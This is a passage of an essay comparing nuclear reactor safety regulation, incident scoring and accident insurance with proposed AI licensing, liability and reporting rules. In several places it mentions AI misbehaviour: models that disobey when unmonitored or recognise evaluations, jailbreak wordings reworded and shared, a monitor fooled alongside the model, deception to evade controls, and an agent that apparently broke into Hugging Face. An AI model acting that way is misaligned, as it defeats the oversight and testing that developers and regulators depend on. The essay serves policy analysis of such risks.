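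In the early 1980s a typical American plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none, and workers' radiation doses had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, and federal rules became stricter over the same period, so INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed it.

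The NRC also scores incidents that do no damage. According to Siu and colleagues, its staff calculate the chance that an incident would have led to core damage, and generally send a larger inspection team when the chance is higher. In the example above, losing grid power would score 0.0024 × 0.2, or about 1 in 2,000. This lets regulators learn from near misses.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

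Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners provide a fund that pays the public's claims after an accident. After a serious accident, the operator gives up most legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims needn't work out whose part failed.

The amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Its two main figures, $500 million per site and $158 million per reactor, still matched the federal regulations on eCFR in August 2026.

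| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Common pool | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeds the total, Congress decides whether to provide more. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. Fukushima's bill of almost $200 billion, including cleanup of the plant itself, is about twelve times the American limit. The cap therefore leaves the public to bear the cost of the worst accidents.

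### Making AI developers prove that a model is safe

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would give AI developers the same burden of proof. A regulator would set a limit for each major risk, and a developer could proceed only after showing that every risk was below its limit. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. *Taking control* (2023) would forbid training above a compute threshold until the developer had provided such evidence.

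The example limits don't specify a time period. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model, and ten developers each released five models a year, the industry's total risk would be 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000, a year. As with the 440 reactors, a limit that sounds strict for one model can allow substantial risk across all of them.

Developers could offer evidence about how a model behaves, how it works inside and how they trained it. In one proposed test, developers must tell two models apart by examining only their internal workings. The models give identical answers, but one would disobey if it detected no monitoring. Wasil and colleagues admitted in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

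The biggest obstacle is the lack of failure rates. Engineers know how often diesel generators fail because they have tested thousands of similar ones, but nobody has such records for an ability that a model gained last month. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 tests that resembled real use, all without a failure.

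Reactor engineers also began with little data. Siu and colleagues note that experts' early guesses about how often accidents would start were too high. But reactor designs changed slowly enough for engineers to collect the data they lacked, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

People also attack AI safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and a separate filter stops 99 percent of the rest. If the two fail independently, one request in 10,000 gets through. But an attacker can reword a request until it works and then share the wording, which will keep working until the developer notices. Reactor risk assessments avoid this problem by leaving out sabotage, which the NRC handles separately, partly by staging mock attacks on plants. AI developers can similarly hire people to attack their models.

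Passing even 300,000 tests would prove little if the model recognised them as tests. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes that developers may be unable to make a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before they train it, and that pauses are likely. Licensing in stages would be more practical than a single licence. Operators test a new reactor at low power before they run it at full power. An AI developer could likewise need separate approval for each step: training a model, using it inside the company, giving it to selected customers and releasing it widely.

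Nuclear safety's use of independent barriers carries over to AI better than its use of exact probabilities. A developer can combine a model's own refusals with filters, account checks and limits on internet access. But barriers that share a weakness can fail together, as backup generators did when their basements flooded at Fukushima. A trick that fools a model may also fool a second copy acting as its monitor. These barriers don't help much with open-weight models, since users can remove most of them.

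### What AI developers must do now

No American law yet requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, but three states have passed laws that impose milder duties. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Main duties for large developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
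| California | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo an independent audit every year | Law takes effect in January 2027, audits begin in 2028 |

Outsiders can read a company's published framework to see what it has promised, and an auditor can check whether it kept the promise. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

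California's definition of a critical incident is also much narrower than the nuclear one. It mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, so the law might not have required a report. Yet other developers could learn from this kind of near miss, as Three Mile Island's operators could have learned from Davis-Besse. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. A single list set by regulators would be better, because a company has an obvious reason to leave its most embarrassing failures off its own list.

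The federal government's 30-day review of new models is officially voluntary. It is based on an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) notes that agencies can't use the order to create mandatory licences or permits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, one draft allowed 90 days, and an earlier one would have made the review compulsory.

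Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that models qualify for review based on a classified test of cyber ability. A model whose only danger is its knowledge of biology might therefore escape it.

OpenAI has asked for stricter rules than these, including independent audits and mandatory federal tests of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

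### Insuring against an AI catastrophe

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI governance should borrow from the rules for nuclear power plants instead of those for nuclear weapons, because the power industry already has rules for accidents too large for ordinary compensation. Trout's 2024 paper adapts those rules to frontier AI. The developer of a model would be solely liable for a catastrophe, even if it had not been careless, and the law would cap the amount and require insurance.

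Liability alone gives a company too little reason to be careful, because the company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it can pay for only a tenth. Trout also suspects that the developers that most underestimate the danger will be the most successful. An insurance premium would make developers pay for some of the risk every year, before anything goes wrong.

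Insurers can also act as inspectors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how the main American nuclear insurer employs its own engineers, inspects plants and charges safer ones less. But some insurers underprice risks to win customers, or reward paperwork instead of safety. Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement for, say, $100 million of cover with many exclusions. He would require only the few leading AI developers to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would not let them use an insurance company that they owned outright.

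Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, acknowledges that such cover is hard to find. His conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 percent of that amount each year, and that few insurers would offer much more than $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. The $500 million of cover for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2 percent.

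He proposes that developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, as reactor owners do for damage to their own plants. The government could threaten to force insurers into a pool if the developers refused. Joint ownership would give rivals a reason to inspect each other. But if only six developers shared a pool as large as the nuclear one, each would have to promise $2.5 billion, and a single disaster might bankrupt the smaller developers.

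It would also be hard to decide which claims to pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. After a meltdown, it is clear which reactor failed, but if a terrorist used AI to help design a germ, investigators might never learn which model he had used or whether it had made a difference. If he had downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it on another continent, a court would also have to decide whether the original developer should pay. Insurance is therefore better suited to a cyberattack by a company's own AI agent, which leaves records, than to a pandemic, and it could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

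### Would licences hold back AI?

Critics of licensing point to the history of nuclear power. American companies ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978 and cancelled dozens of earlier orders. Two reactors finished in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Coal plants supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have produced, and their smoke has killed far more Americans than nuclear accidents have. If licensing similarly delayed AI that could find new medicines, people would die of diseases those medicines could have treated.

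Regulation was only one reason companies cancelled reactors. Many cancellations came before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected and interest rates rose. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes an analysis of the risks a company faced over the 12 to 14 years before a new plant opened, such as a future president or regulator who might oppose nuclear power, or an accident elsewhere that might turn the public against it. France built more than fifty reactors in about 25 years, under state supervision, by repeating a few standard designs. A regulator can therefore be strict without stopping an industry, but unpredictable rules are very expensive.

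Delay matters more for AI than for reactors in one respect, because a reactor can run for sixty years but a model may be among the best for only six months. A 30-day review would use up a sixth of that time, which is a good reason to keep reviews short and begin them during training.

The Decoder adds that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. A $20 million safety case would be ruinous for a company with $30 million in revenue, though trivial for one with $10 billion. However, a company that small is unlikely to be training a frontier model. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations described earlier would cost about $170 million, so the safety case would add about 12 percent. Requiring licences only for projects of this kind would exempt most small developers. As training gets cheaper,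 though, regulators would have to choose between exempting dangerous models and burdening small companies.

The largest companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the American watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years to please the industry. Devanney instead dismisses the NRC's inspectors as inept "paperwork pushers". Both complaints could be right, because an agency can demand too much paperwork for new designs and still be lenient with old plants. An AI regulator would need enough technical staff to avoid both mistakes, and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

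### Applying the four-step test

American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melting. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be less than 2 percent. At one per 10,000, it would be about 67 percent. So American plants have probably been fairly safe since 1979, although we can't tell from the record how much of that safety is due to licences, INPO or insurance.

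| Nuclear measure | Condition it relied on | Does AI meet it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before operation | Known failure rates and slowly changing designs | Not for new abilities | Approval in stages |
| Several barriers | Barriers that don't share a weakness | Partly for closed models, hardly at all for open-weight ones | Different kinds of safeguard, plus hired attackers |
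| Shared incident reports | Companies that suffer from one another's accidents | Mostly | None needed, but the law should cover near misses |
| Compulsory insurance and a common pool | Harm with a clear source, and many owners to share the cost | Only for some kinds of harm | A jointly owned insurer, with government cover for larger losses |

Incident reporting is the best place to start, because it doesn't require agreement on how much risk is acceptable and would supply data that the other measures lack. Developers should report how many tests they ran as well as how many went wrong, since regulators and insurers need both numbers to estimate a failure rate. Ten escapes in 1,000 tests, for example, would suggest a rate of about 1 percent under those conditions.
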